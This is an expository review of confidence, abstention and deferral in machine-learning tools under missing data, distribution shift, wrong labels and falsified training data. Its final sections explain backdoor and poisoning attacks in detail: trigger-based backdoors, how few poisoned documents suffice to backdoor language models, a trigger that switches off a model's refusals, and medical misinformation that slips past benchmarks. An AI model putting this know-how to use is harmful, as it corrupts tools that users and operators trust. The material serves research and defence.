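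Confidence rose with the amount of evidence more than with its value. On questions where each paragraph supplies the clue needed to use the next, confidence reached 0.71 after the first two paragraphs, although the success rate was 0.06. In one clinical case, a newborn had a bowel disorder that only a biopsy could confirm. Given the history alone, the model's confidence was 0.96 and two of its ten answers were right. After an X-ray was added, its confidence was 0.99 and four of ten answers were right.

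Training on the measured success rates largely fixed this. Confidence after two paragraphs fell from 0.71 to 0.16, and confidence for the newborn with an X-ray fell to 0.51. Training only on complete records worked less well on every measure, so developers who want a tool to handle missing data should include incomplete records in its training. The improvement carried over only partly to real hospital admissions. A model trained on exam-style cases ranked them better than before, but its Brier score on them worsened from 0.124 to 0.167.

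### Fewer video frames

In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 300 multiple-choice questions about short video clips, first showing it up to 18 frames of each clip and then only six. The model's median stated confidence was 0.9 both times. Confidence hardly changed with two-thirds of the frames removed, so Ortiz concludes that the model doesn't recognise when it lacks evidence.

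When data were missing, the error rate rose only from 23.6% to 27.4%, probably because many questions need just a few frames. Confidence should follow accuracy, and average stated confidence fell by close to the right amount, from 0.832 to 0.804. At a threshold of 0.71, the tool withheld more answers when data were missing, as an operator would want. The acceptance rate dropped from 63.7% to 53.7%, and selective risk stayed at about 9%.

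Two results do support Ortiz's conclusion. In a version of the test that used token probabilities, taking the six frames only from the first half of the clip lowered accuracy by 5.1 percentage points but average confidence by only 1.0. On questions that ask what or where something is, the tool accepted 81 of 100 answers with either number of frames, while the errors among them rose from about 6 to 11, a rise small enough to be due to chance.

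### Questions without enough information

Most other experiments remove so much information that the right response is to abstain. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 language models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. One question is how much of a drug to give a dog, given the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. They deleted the background from some maths and science problems, leaving only the final question.

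Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Two models fine-tuned for reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, often because they invented the missing facts. Their written reasoning sometimes included doubts that the final answer left out. One would expect this from training that rewards right answers and gives nothing for "I don't know". A prompt describing when to abstain helped both kinds of model.

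Those models are now old, and newer ones do better. In July 2026, Afrasyab (*Evaluating medical AI under missing information*) removed the patient description from 100 medical exam questions and added the option "not enough information". Claude Opus 4.8 still chose a definite answer 20 times, GPT-5.5 17 times, Gemini 3.5 Flash 15 times and Grok 4.3 10 times. The models would probably have done so more often if the prompt had not mentioned that the information might be insufficient.

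Afrasyab also cut the second half of the user's last message in 50 medical conversations, this time without offering an option to abstain. Models from other companies judged 8% to 33% of the replies too definite. A clinician who read 50 of the replies without knowing their source judged 52% suitably cautious, compared with 66–84% for the judging models. Some of the definite replies may have been reasonable, however, because Afrasyab audited 33 of the shortened prompts and found that 14 could still be answered.

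*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, August 2026) did not withhold any facts about patients, although it describes its subject as missing clinical information. In one test, 500 medical questions came with added warnings that details might be missing. GPT-5's accuracy stayed at 82–84% and its confidence at about 80%. The paper treats the steady confidence as a failure, but that confidence was correct because nothing was missing.

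The other test replaced the right option with "insufficient information". GPT-5 chose that option only 19% of the time, but its average confidence fell from 0.81 to 0.69. Llama 3, a much smaller model, chose it 16% of the time, with an average confidence of 0.97. A confidence threshold of 0.8 would have stopped most of GPT-5's errors and almost none of Llama 3's.

Abstention rates vary widely between studies. In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), models abstained on only 13% of the altered medical questions where human raters thought they should. *Auditable Clinical Timeline Reconstruction with Provenance-Aware Evidence Graphs* (2026) describes a small model trained to detect whether a clinical note contained the evidence it needed. It answered 148 of 150 intact notes and abstained on 297 of 300 from which the researchers had removed or masked the evidence. Detecting a known type of gap is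 evidently much easier than detecting any gap that might occur.

### Checking whether the answer depends on the evidence

A language model can also fill a gap from memory. If asked who runs a company, it may give a name it learned in training even when the documents supplied don't mention one. In *Twin Worlds*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) detect this by replacing the names in the question and documents with invented ones. If the answer comes from the documents, it should change to match the invented names. The method makes three altered versions, translates the answers back to the original names and abstains unless at least two of the three agree with the original answer.

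In one example, the question is which position the footballer Gareth Bale played in his final season, but the document states only that he was a winger for much of his career. The model first answered "winger". With invented names in place of the real ones, it answered "winger" once and found no information twice, so the method abstained.

GPT-5.1 abstained on 5% of a set of unanswerable questions by itself and on 70% with this method. On HotpotQA, a set of answerable questions, the method abstained only 0.3% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues also report that the method abstained on 71% of 200 hard cases, compared with 9% and 11% for two rival methods. But they picked those cases because both rivals favoured answering, so the comparison exaggerates the method's advantage. Four other methods that were not used to select the cases abstained on 18–31%.

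The method requires extra model calls and works only where names matter. It also checks whether an answer follows from the documents, so it offers no protection if the documents are false.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Sometimes the inputs are complete but the outcome is missing. For example, a bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, discuss this selective labels problem, in which past decisions hide the true outcome of some cases. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail, where nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other examples in medical testing, child welfare, hiring and content moderation.

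*The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) analyses a German bank that received 9,780 credit applications and accepted 4,000. Of those borrowers, 169 (4.2%) defaulted. The bank rejected the other 5,780 applicants because it thought them more likely to default, and nothing else is known about them. The default rate for all applicants would be 1.7% if all the rejected applicants would have repaid, and 60.8% if none would have. A tool could therefore be perfectly calibrated on the 4,000 borrowers and badly overconfident about everyone else, and no one could tell from the bank's records.

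Collecting more records of the same kind doesn't help show which tool is more accurate. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) gives an example in which outcomes are visible for a quarter of cases, half of them "yes" and half "no". A tool that always answers "no" and one that always answers "yes" are each wrong on half the visible cases. If every hidden outcome is "no", their error rates over all cases are 12.5% and 87.5%, respectively. If every hidden outcome is "yes", the two rates are reversed.

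Narrowing the range requires an assumption about the hidden cases. Mansouri assumes a limit on how much the odds of an outcome can differ between hidden and visible cases with the same recorded details. If, ignoring those details, the odds of default among the German bank's rejected applicants are within a factor of three of the odds among its borrowers, the overall default rate must lie between 2.6% and 8.6%. The bank can't verify the factor of three from its records, so it has to come from another source.

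Standard corrections make the stronger assumption that rejected applicants would behave like accepted ones with the same details. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) states that this requires outcomes to be missing at random given the records, and every type of case to have had some chance of being observed. A judge who reacts to something outside the file breaks the first condition. A bank that rejects everyone below a certain score breaks the second, because it has no similar borrowers to learn from.

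Differences between decision-makers can help make up for missing outcomes. Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, use the fact that one loan officer might have accepted an applicant whom another rejected. Comparing officers is valid only if they receive similar applicants. De-Arteaga and colleagues instead substitute experts' consistent decisions for some missing outcomes. This works if the experts are right when they agree, but it copies any bias they share.

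The most direct remedy is to recover some of the hidden outcomes. For example, a hospital might trace patients who went elsewhere for treatment. Mansouri's method first recovers the outcomes that would reduce uncertainty most relative to their cost. In tests on loans whose outcomes Mansouri had deliberately hidden, recovering about 16% of them this way removed a median of 61% of the estimated uncertainty about large losses, compared with 16% for a random selection.

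### Missing expert judgements

Training a deferral rule also requires data on how accurate the person is. Mozannar and Sontag's loss uses the person's answer on every training case, but an insurer's archive may contain an adjuster's independent opinion on only some claims.

Treating a missing opinion as a wrong one makes the tool defer too little. Suppose an adjuster is right 90% of the time, but half the opinions are missing at random. The tool's estimate of the adjuster's accuracy then falls to 45%. On a claim where "valid" has a probability of 0.7, the outputs are 0.7 ÷ 1.45 = 0.48 for "valid" and 0.45 ÷ 1.45 = 0.31 for "defer". Because the output for "valid" is higher, the tool decides the claim itself, with a 30% chance of error instead of the adjuster's 10%.

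Applying the deferral term only where an opinion exists avoids this, provided the gaps don't depend on whether the adjuster would have been right. They might depend on it if, for example, adjusters write down an opinion only when they feel sure. Adjusters could then be right on 95% of the claims with an opinion and 60% of an equal number without one. Their accuracy across all the claims would be 77.5%, but the rule would learn 95% and defer claims that the tool would get right 85% of the time.

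Deferral creates a new gap in the data, because adjusters see only the claims the rule sends them. Occasionally referring claims at random, as Dang and colleagues' method does, would help fill it.

### Remedies and their assumptions

A missingness indicator is an extra input that records whether a value is absent. In the blood-marker example, a tool with this input can learn from past diagnoses that untested patients have a 26% risk, without data on why doctors skipped the test. This works even for data missing not at random, but only if the reasons for the gaps stay the same. If the hospital starts testing everyone and only broken equipment causes gaps, the correct risk for patients with a missing value becomes 50%, but the tool still reports 26%. Training the tool also requires the diagnoses of untested patients, which may be unavailable because of selective labels.

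Multiple imputation fills in a missing value several times with plausible values, runs the tool on each completed record and averages the results. If tests are lost at random, about half of the copies get a high marker and the average risk is 50%. Filling in a single value would give 10% or 90% and hide that uncertainty. Standard multiple imputation assumes that data are missing at random given the rest of the record. If doctors skip the test for patients who look well and don't record that impression, 80% of the filled-in markers are high and the average risk is 74% instead of 26%. Missing data can also make prediction sets unreliable, because their coverage may hold across all patients but fail for those who weren't tested.

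The third remedy is to request the missing item. This does not require knowing why the item is missing, but it assumes that someone can get it in time and that the result will be accurate. A tool that has already filled in "normal" will not make the request. Whether to order a test also depends on its burden relative to the errors it prevents. For patients with a 26% risk, answering "no disease" is wrong 26% of the time and answering after the test is wrong 10% of the time, so the test is worth ordering if its burden is less than that of 0.16 errors per patient. At a 50% risk, the threshold is 0.40 errors.

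## Confidence when data are skewed or mislabelled

A complete record can also mislead a tool, if the tool learned from a different mix of cases or from wrong answers.

### Three kinds of skew

Covariate shift is a change in the inputs a tool receives, while the correct answer for any given input stays the same. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, give the example of a system that learned to find abnormal lung scans before 2019 and then meets COVID-19. Label shift is a change in how common each answer is, while the cases behind each answer look the same as before. This can happen when a test from a specialist clinic, where half the patients have a disease, moves to general screening, where 5% do. Label noise means that some recorded answers are wrong, as when an insurer's archive lists a fraudulent claim as valid because nobody caught it. (Goldwasser and colleagues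 use "label shift" for something else, a change in the rule that makes an answer correct, such as a new law on illegal images.)

Covariate shift can affect calibration only if a tool's probabilities are wrong for some inputs, and real tools are less accurate on inputs that were rare in their training data. Suppose an insurer's calibration data contain 950 city claims with an error rate of 4% and 50 village claims with an error rate of 20%. The overall error rate is 4.8%, but it will rise to 12% if half of the claims come from villages. The insurer can estimate the new rate by giving each village claim more weight, and prediction sets can be corrected in a similar way. The estimate depends heavily on only ten village errors, and it would be impossible if the data contained no village claims.

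### When positive cases become rare

Suppose a pattern in a blood sample appears in 9% of people with a disease and 1% of people without it. Among 2,000 clinic patients, half of whom have the disease, the pattern appears in 90 sick patients and 10 healthy ones, so a calibrated tool reports a 90% probability of disease. Among 2,000 people at a screening centre, 100 have the disease and 1,900 don't. The pattern appears in 9 sick people and 19 healthy ones, so the right probability is 9 ÷ 28, or 32%.

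The same correction works for any score if one uses odds, the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease:

new odds = old odds × (new prevalence odds ÷ old prevalence odds)

A probability of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9. When prevalence falls from 50% to 5%, the prevalence odds fall from 1 to 0.05 ÷ 0.95 = 1/19. The new odds are therefore 9 ÷ 19 = 0.47, which is a probability of 0.47 ÷ 1.47 = 0.32.

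Without this correction, a tool would answer "disease" with 90% confidence for patients like the first and be wrong 68% of the time. For patients like the second, it would answer "no disease" with 80% confidence and be right 98.7% of the time. The correction reverses the ranking of the two answers as well as changing their calibration. The best answer for the first patient becomes "no disease" at 68%, well below the second patient's 98.7%, so a threshold of 80% would now defer the first patient and keep the second.

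The correction is valid only if the scores were calibrated in the clinic, the operator knows the new prevalence, and each pattern is as common among the sick and among the healthy as it was in the clinic. The last condition fails if screening finds milder disease that leaves fainter traces in the blood. It also fails if the disease is rarer only because the people at the screening centre are younger. A tool that accounts for age would then correctly report 90% for an older patient, and the correction would wrongly cut this to 32%. The operator cannot tell from the fall in prevalence alone whether the correction is valid.

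An operator can estimate the new prevalence without waiting for diagnoses. If the tool flags 90% of sick people and 10% of healthy ones, and it flags 14% of the people at the screening centre, the prevalence must be 5%, because 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.14. This estimate relies on the same assumption about unchanged patterns.

### The selective-classification gap

In October 2025 Rabanser and Papernot proposed a way to measure how far a tool's ranking is from perfect. With a perfect ranking, a tool accepts all its right answers before any wrong one. If its accuracy over all cases is a, its accuracy at acceptance rate c is then 1 as long as c is no greater than a, and a ÷ c after that. The selective-classification gap is the difference between this ideal and the tool's actual accuracy. For the insurer's tool that makes 115 errors on 1,000 claims, the gap is as follows:

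| Acceptance rate | Accuracy with perfect ranking | Actual accuracy | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100% | 98.0% | 2.0 |
| 80% | 100% | 95.0% | 5.0 |
| 90% | 98.3% | 92.2% | 6.1 |
| 100% | 88.5% | 88.5% | 0 |

Rabanser and Papernot prove that the gap is no larger than the sum of five terms:

- Noise: some accepted cases are so ambiguous that even the best possible answer is often wrong.
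- Limited models: the classifier may be too simple to find the best answer.
- Ranking error: the tool accepts the wrong cases, given its own chance of being right on each.
- Sampling error: a finite test set gives an imprecise result, by an amount that halves when the set is four times as large.
- Everything else, chiefly incomplete training and distribution shift.

The terms can overlap because a better model often ranks better too, so the sum is only a rough guide to possible causes. Noise can affect the gap a great deal. On multiple-choice exam questions, the average gap of Gemma 3 4B, a small language model, was 0.018 on the easiest quarter and 0.316 on the noisiest.

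Temperature scaling doesn't close the gap because it rarely changes how cases rank by confidence. Two cases can swap places only if their other logits differ in a particular way. In one example, an answer with logits of −2, −3 and −3 has a confidence of 0.576 and one with logits of 0, −0.1 and −3 has 0.512. A temperature of 3 reverses their order, with scores of 0.411 and 0.428. The researchers also trained a second network to predict a classifier's errors from its internal features. On CIFAR-100 and a set of car photographs, this network detected many errors that the classifier's own confidence had missed, with or without temperature scaling. It improved the averaged scores of five networks only slightly.

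Rabanser and Papernot tested distribution shift on two sets of real images. CIFAR-10C adds 15 kinds of damage, such as blur, fog and heavy compression, to ordinary photographs at five levels of severity. In Camelyon17, a classifier looks for cancer in tissue slides from a hospital that supplied none of its training data. The gap between actual and ideal accuracy widened as the damage grew more severe, and it also widened on slides from the new hospital. Part of this increase comes from the higher error rate itself, since a tool that makes more errors has more of them to rank wrongly. With a random ranking, for instance, the gap at low acceptance rates equals the error rate. The wider gaps agree with *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, a 2019 study by Ovadia and colleagues, which Rabanser and Papernot cite as evidence that many measures of uncertainty get worse under shift.

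### Abstaining under any shift

A tool that must answer every case cannot keep its error rate low under every possible shift. The new cases may resemble nothing in the training data, and an attacker who finds one input that the tool gets wrong can submit it repeatedly. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a guarantee is possible if the tool may abstain and can examine a batch of new cases before deciding which to answer.

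They call their framework PQ learning, where P is the distribution of the training cases and Q that of the new ones. The learner receives n cases from P with the right answers and n cases from Q without answers. It returns a classifier and a rule for which cases to answer. With high probability, the result must satisfy

share of Q answered wrongly + share of P withheld ≤ ε.

The limit on abstention applies to P, although the tool will be used on Q. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) explains that a general limit on Q is impossible because the two distributions may be very different. If they do not overlap, the tool may have to withhold everything. The share of Q withheld is at most the share of P withheld plus the total variation distance between P and Q, which is the smallest share of cases one would have to replace to turn one distribution into the other.

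The algorithm, Rejectron, first trains a classifier in the usual way. It then searches for a second rule of the same type that agrees with the classifier on the training cases but disagrees on many of the new ones. The training data can't show which of the two is right, so Rejectron withholds its prediction for every case on which they disagree and searches again. It stops when no such rule disagrees with the classifier on more than a share ε of the new cases.

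This works because the correct rule matches all the training answers, which makes it a possible rival. If the classifier still got more than a fraction ε of the new cases wrong, the correct rule would disagree with it on those cases and the search would continue. Rejectron uses no confidence scores, so it can withhold a case that the classifier would have answered wrongly with high confidence.

The price is a large amount of data. With probability 1 − δ, the share of new cases answered wrongly is at most 2ε* and the share of training-type cases withheld is at most ε*, where

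ε* = √(8d ln(2n) ÷ n) + 8 ln(16 ÷ δ) ÷ n

and d measures how flexible the type of rule is. For a simple type with d = 10 and a probability of 95%, 100,000 cases of each kind guarantee only that the tool answers at most 20% wrongly and withholds at most 10%. With 10 million, the limits are 2.3% and 1.2%. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for some types of rule, no method can make the total shrink faster than √(d ÷ n).

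The guarantee also assumes that some rule of the chosen type is always correct, both before and after the shift. If the best available rule is wrong on a share η of cases, no method can guarantee a total much below √η, which is around 10% for η = 1%, up to a constant factor. In a small experiment on handwritten letters, a version of Rejectron trained only on lower-case letters was accurate on the letters it accepted. Most of the letters it rejected were capitals or copies of a letter that the classifier got wrong.

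*Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) returns to Chow's fixed penalty for each abstention. Its method also achieves bounds similar to those of PQ learning on average, while the PQ algorithm gives useful but suboptimal results under that penalty.

### Stopping partway through a task

In tasks such as driving, each decision affects the next situation, so one mistake can take a tool into conditions unlike any in its training data. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends PQ learning to such tasks. The learner is given an expert's situations and actions in a familiar environment, but only the situations in a new one. For example, a self-driving car company might have full records from its own vehicles but only dashcam footage from another city, which doesn't record how the driver steered.

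The method, SeqRejectron, picks a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that matches the expert's recorded actions, and a small group of rival policies that also match them. The tool acts as long as all the rivals agree with its policy and stops at the first disagreement, when a person can take over. With n demonstrations from each environment and N candidate policies, the chance of stopping in the familiar environment is at most about √(log N ÷ n). The same limit applies to the extra loss before stopping in the new environment, as a share of the highest possible loss. The number of rivals needed does not grow with the length of the task. Using Rejectron separately at every step would require an amount of data that grows with the square of the number of steps.

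For policies that choose actions partly at random, the method adds up small differences between the policies' probabilities and stops when the total exceeds a budget. Goel and colleagues tested a simplified version, in which an expert took over after each stop:

| Task | What changed | Share of the gap to the expert closed | Tasks stopped in the familiar environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 40% more mass | 99.8% | 2.4% |
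| Crazy Climber | Harder game mode | 98% | 6.2% |
| Freeway | Harder game mode | 89% | 2.4% |
| Space Invaders | Harder game mode | 61% | 3.5% |
| Two-legged walker | Motors at 40% of normal torque | 51% | 1.6% |

SeqRejectron achieved these good results with few unnecessary stops, but there is little evidence that choosing the rivals carefully helped. Careful choice clearly beat random choice only on the pendulum. On the other tasks, a random group or a simple vote among policies did about as well. The method also needs the shift to produce unfamiliar situations early enough to act on. When the walker received a single shove at the start, SeqRejectron closed none of the gap, because the later situations looked normal.

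The theory assumes that the expert can take over at any moment without any loss, which a driver looking at a phone cannot do. In one version of Space Invaders, a late handover led to worse results than no handover. The method also requires recordings of an expert in the new environment, which may not exist before the tool is deployed. It sets no limit on how often the tool stops in that environment.

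### How abstention can widen gaps between groups

A confidence threshold that lowers the average error rate can raise it for some people. Suppose a tool gets 45 of 900 city claims and 30 of 100 village claims wrong. The insurer withholds the tool's decisions on the 200 claims with the lowest confidence, which include 180 city claims (36 wrong) and 20 village claims (2 wrong). The error rate on the remaining claims falls from 7.5% to about 4.6% overall but rises from 30% to 35% for village claims.

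| | Error rate on all claims | Error rate on accepted claims |
|---|---|---|
| City | 5.0% | 1.25% (9 of 720) |
| Village | 30% | 35% (28 of 80) |
| Together | 7.5% | 4.6% (37 of 800) |

The tool accepts 80% of claims from both places, so comparing acceptance rates would not reveal the problem.

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found this pattern in real data. They used five datasets in which a model can take a shortcut that usually works, such as identifying a water bird by the water behind it, and examined the groups for which the shortcut fails. Average accuracy rose on every dataset as the model withheld more answers, but the worst group's accuracy fell steadily when the model predicted hair colour from photographs of celebrities. On three other datasets, the worst group's accuracy rose and fell, with little overall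 gain. On the last, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, withholding half the answers raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75% and the next-worst group's from 77% to 95%.

One of the three mixed results is medically important. Doctors often treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then fails on patients who have fluid but no tube, who may not have been diagnosed or treated. The model can classify such a patient's scan as normal with high confidence, in which case a confidence threshold will not send it to a radiologist.

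Jones and colleagues also compared each model with a hypothetical one that gave the same number of right and wrong answers but distributed them randomly across groups. The real models did substantially worse on the worst-performing group. When the researchers trained models for similar accuracy in all groups before adding a threshold, abstention helped every group. This method requires a group label for each training case, which developers often don't have.

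Later papers add that error rates alone can be misleading. According to *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026), a group's error rate may be low only because the model abstained on most of the group, so evaluators should also report acceptance rates. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that uncertainty is often concentrated in under-represented groups, and that abstention can then amplify existing disparities. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) objects that most methods check only broad groups and miss differences between small subgroups.

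Abstention rates are sometimes similar across groups. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) tested three models that predict students' answers, with a threshold that withheld 20% of predictions overall. The models withheld 19–22% of predictions for every gender category, but the rate rose with age, from 15–18% in the younger school years to 22–29% in the older ones. The paper does not describe this as unfair, because no group had more abstentions than the difficulty of its cases would suggest. Equal abstention rates don't guarantee equal accuracy, as the village claims show.

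Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar warning about their own method, PQ learning. Commercial systems that infer gender from photographs have been highly inaccurate on dark-skinned faces, probably because of the faces they were trained on. PQ learning might instead withhold answers for most dark-skinned people, which can also be harmful. The researchers recommend collecting more diverse training data or not using machine learning at all.

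### Wrong labels

Wrong labels change what a confidence score means. Suppose 40% of invalid claims in an archive carry the label "valid" because nobody detected the fraud, while all the valid claims have the right label. If a claim is truly valid with probability p, a tool that learns the archive perfectly will report

q = p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.6p.

A claim that is 75% likely to be valid gets a score of 85%, and one that is 30% likely to be valid gets 58%, so the tool calls it valid. A claim that is certainly invalid still gets 40%, so the tool can never be more than 60% confident in "invalid". With a threshold of 80%, the tool would send every "invalid" answer to a person and accept "valid" answers with up to a one-in-three chance of being wrong. If the calibration data come from the same archive, the tool will appear perfectly calibrated.

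An insurer that knew the 40% figure could recover the true probability as p = (q − 0.4) ÷ 0.6. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (de Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues, September 2026) uses abstention to estimate such rates from the mislabelled data itself. For each class, a selective classifier accepts only the cases that most clearly belong to it, and the labels on those cases show how often each mistake occurs. With two classes and 1,000 accepted cases, sampling error is at most 8.6 percentage points with 95% probability, and 10,000 cases reduce this to 2.7. Any accepted cases that don't truly belong to the class add further error.

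The method assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. De Juan and colleagues note that it has worked in practice even where this may not hold exactly. The assumption looks doubtful for fraud, because the frauds that escaped detection are probably the skilful ones. The most obvious frauds would then have mostly correct labels, and the estimate would be well below 40%.

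Mislabelled data also harm deferral rules, which learn from the labels whether the tool or the adjuster was right. Suppose 20% of the labels on a type of claim are flipped at random, and the true accuracy is 85% for the tool and 95% for the adjuster. Measured against the flipped labels, their accuracies are 71% and 77%, so the apparent gain from deferring shrinks from 10 points to 6. If a gain of at least 8 points is needed to justify the adjuster's time, the tool will keep claims it should defer. If the archive's labels are instead the adjuster's own past verdicts, the adjuster appears to be right every time and the tool defers too much.

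*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, May 2026) compared deferral rules on damaged versions of CIFAR-100 and of MedMNIST, a collection of small medical images. It reported results for three kinds of damage: random wrong labels in ten classes, very few examples of most classes, and an expert that had seen only a fifth of the examples outside its speciality. The experts were neural networks, usually larger than the one deferring to them.

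The new rule gives each past case two weights, one that is high if the tool did well on it and one that is high if the expert did. It then learns to tell the two sets of weighted cases apart, and defers a new case to the expert if it looks more typical of the expert's successes. All the rules performed similarly on clean data. On damaged data, the new rule usually came first or second and was consistently better than a simple confidence threshold. A rule that directly estimates when the expert is right and the tool wrong beat the new rule in some tests, but failed badly on tissue images with a specialist expert.

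In all these experiments, the researchers trained the deferral rule on a separate set of cases with correct labels. The results therefore support keeping such a set, but they don't show how the rules would perform without one. Random errors are also milder than those of an attacker who chooses which labels to falsify.

### Detecting a shift

Since skewed data can leave confidence high, Rabanser and Papernot recommend combining abstention with a separate check for shift. The usual check is a two-sample test, which compares a batch of new inputs with older ones and calculates how often chance alone would produce such a large difference. It doesn't require correct answers, but it also flags harmless changes, such as a new letterhead on repair invoices. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) builds on Rejectron to test for harmful shifts. This could work because,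 by the reasoning behind Rejectron, a harmless change should create few new disagreements between rival rules.

Any test on a whole batch can miss a change in a small group, because the unaffected cases dilute it. Suppose village claims make up 2% of the total and their error rate doubles from 5% to 10%. The overall rate rises by only 0.1 percentage points. For that rise to equal two standard errors, a common rough standard for detection, the insurer would need about 190,000 claims with known outcomes. If it tracked village claims separately, it would need about 76 of them, which it would have after about 3,800 claims in total. The same dilution affects tests on inputs or confidence scores.

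PQ learning has the same weakness. Rejectron stops once no rival classifier disagrees on more than a fraction ε of the new cases. With ε at 3%, the tool could therefore get every village claim wrong and still meet the guarantee.

Tracking groups separately requires someone to think of the right group beforehand. An insurer that monitors villages may still miss a problem with one make of car. Tracking every possible group creates false alarms. With 100 groups and a 5% false-alarm rate per test, about five groups will trigger an alarm each round even if nothing has changed. A stricter standard for each group reduces false alarms, but more claims are then needed to detect a real change.

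## Confidence when training data are falsified

Random labelling errors are spread over many cases, but an attacker can concentrate false records where they do the most damage. Suppose an insurer's archive contains 100,000 claims, and 1,000 of them have a wrong label at random. A tool that learns this archive perfectly can still be up to 99% confident, and few of its answers change. Now suppose the original labels are all correct, but an attacker adds 80 false records with one garage's letterhead, labelled "valid". If the archive has only 20 other claims from that garage, all invalid, the tool learns that such claims are valid 80% of the time. If it refers claims to a person only when its confidence is below 80%, it will approve the garage's next fraudulent claim without review. With 1,000 false records, the tool's confidence rises to 98%.

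The tool has learned the falsehood as a fact, so its confidence does not indicate the error. Testing on clean data may also miss the error, because those data contain few or no claims from this garage. Testing on data from the poisoned archive is even more misleading, because those data include some of the false records and the tool appears to get them right.

The letterhead in this example is a trigger, and the response the attacker has attached to it is a backdoor. A tool with a backdoor behaves normally until the trigger appears. Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues note in *Confidential Guardian* (2025) that the wrong answers the tool then gives often come with high confidence.

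### How little false data is enough

In the example, the 80 false records have to outweigh only the 20 true ones from the same garage. The other 99,980 claims make no difference, so a larger archive would offer no protection.

Language models show a similar pattern. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data, designed to make a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. With 250 documents the backdoor worked at every model size, though these made up only 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. With 100 it did not work reliably at any size. The models wrote normally when the trigger was absent.

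Gibberish is easy to notice, so users of a decision tool would soon detect this backdoor. In a second set of experiments, which is more relevant to deferral, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an existing chat model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean ones rose from 1,000 to 100,000. The model still refused harmful requests without the trigger, and it did about as well on standard benchmarks as one fine-tuned on clean data.

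The study did not test whether a backdoor planted in the original training text would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a product. In one experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Anthropic says the pattern may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviour. It also considers poisoning somewhat easier to defend against than to carry out, because the attacker must choose the false data before the defender inspects the dataset and the model.

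A study from New York University, published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, planted false medical claims without any trigger. Tangermann reports in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI’s Training Data Is Misinformation* that the researchers replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens with vaccine misinformation. This took 2,000 articles, which a language model wrote for $5, and increased harmful content in the trained model's output by 4.8%. According to TechSpot, the poisoned models also produced more harmful content on medical topics that the researchers had not targeted, but they did about as well as clean models on all five medical benchmarks. An operator who relied on the benchmarks would have had no reason to reject them. Neither different prompts nor further training on instructions fixed the harmful output.

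The New York team estimated that the same attack on a model trained on two trillion tokens would take 40,000 articles. This assumes that the poisoned share must stay constant, but Souly and colleagues found that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents, not their share. The two findings may be compatible, because a trigger phrase appears almost nowhere else in the training text, while false claims about vaccines compete with many true ones, whose number grows with the dataset.

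The New York team tested one defence that compares the model's statements with a database of established medical relationships instead of relying on the model's confidence. According to NYU Langone, it caught 91.9% of the harmful content in a simulation. Such a check requires a trusted source of facts, which exists for drug interactions but not for whether a particular car was in an accident.

Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024) showed in *Uncertainty is Fragile* that tampering during training can change the uncertainty a language model reports without changing its answers.

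### Voting over separate parts of the data

Because nobody can check every record in a large training set, some defences limit the effect that a few false records can have. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) divide the training set into separate parts, train one classifier on each part and let the classifiers vote. A fixed formula assigns each example to a part based only on the example's content, so adding or removing one example changes only one part and at most one vote.

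Suppose there are 100 parts, and 70 classifiers vote "valid" and 30 "invalid". In the worst case, each poisoned example turns one vote from "valid" to "invalid". After 19 such changes the vote is 51 to 49 and the answer is still "valid". After 20 it is 50 to 50, and the outcome depends on the rule for breaking ties. In general, the number of examples that an attacker can add or remove without changing the answer is at least

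(n₁ − n₂ − t) ÷ 2, rounded down,

where n₁ is the number of votes for the winning answer, n₂ is the number for the runner-up, and t is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 if not. For a vote of 70 to 30, this gives 19 or 20. Up to 19 poisoned examples therefore cannot change the answer, whatever the tie-breaking rule.

This certificate holds regardless of what the false examples look like or how much the attacker knows, provided that training is repeatable, so that the same part of the data always produces the same classifier. An altered example counts as two changes, because the original disappears from one part and the altered version may end up in another. A tolerance of 19 changes therefore covers only nine altered examples.

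If the attacker can change only labels, a variant of the method does better. Each classifier learns from all the inputs without their labels, plus the labels in its own part. An example's label has no effect on which part it goes into, so a false label affects one vote instead of two.

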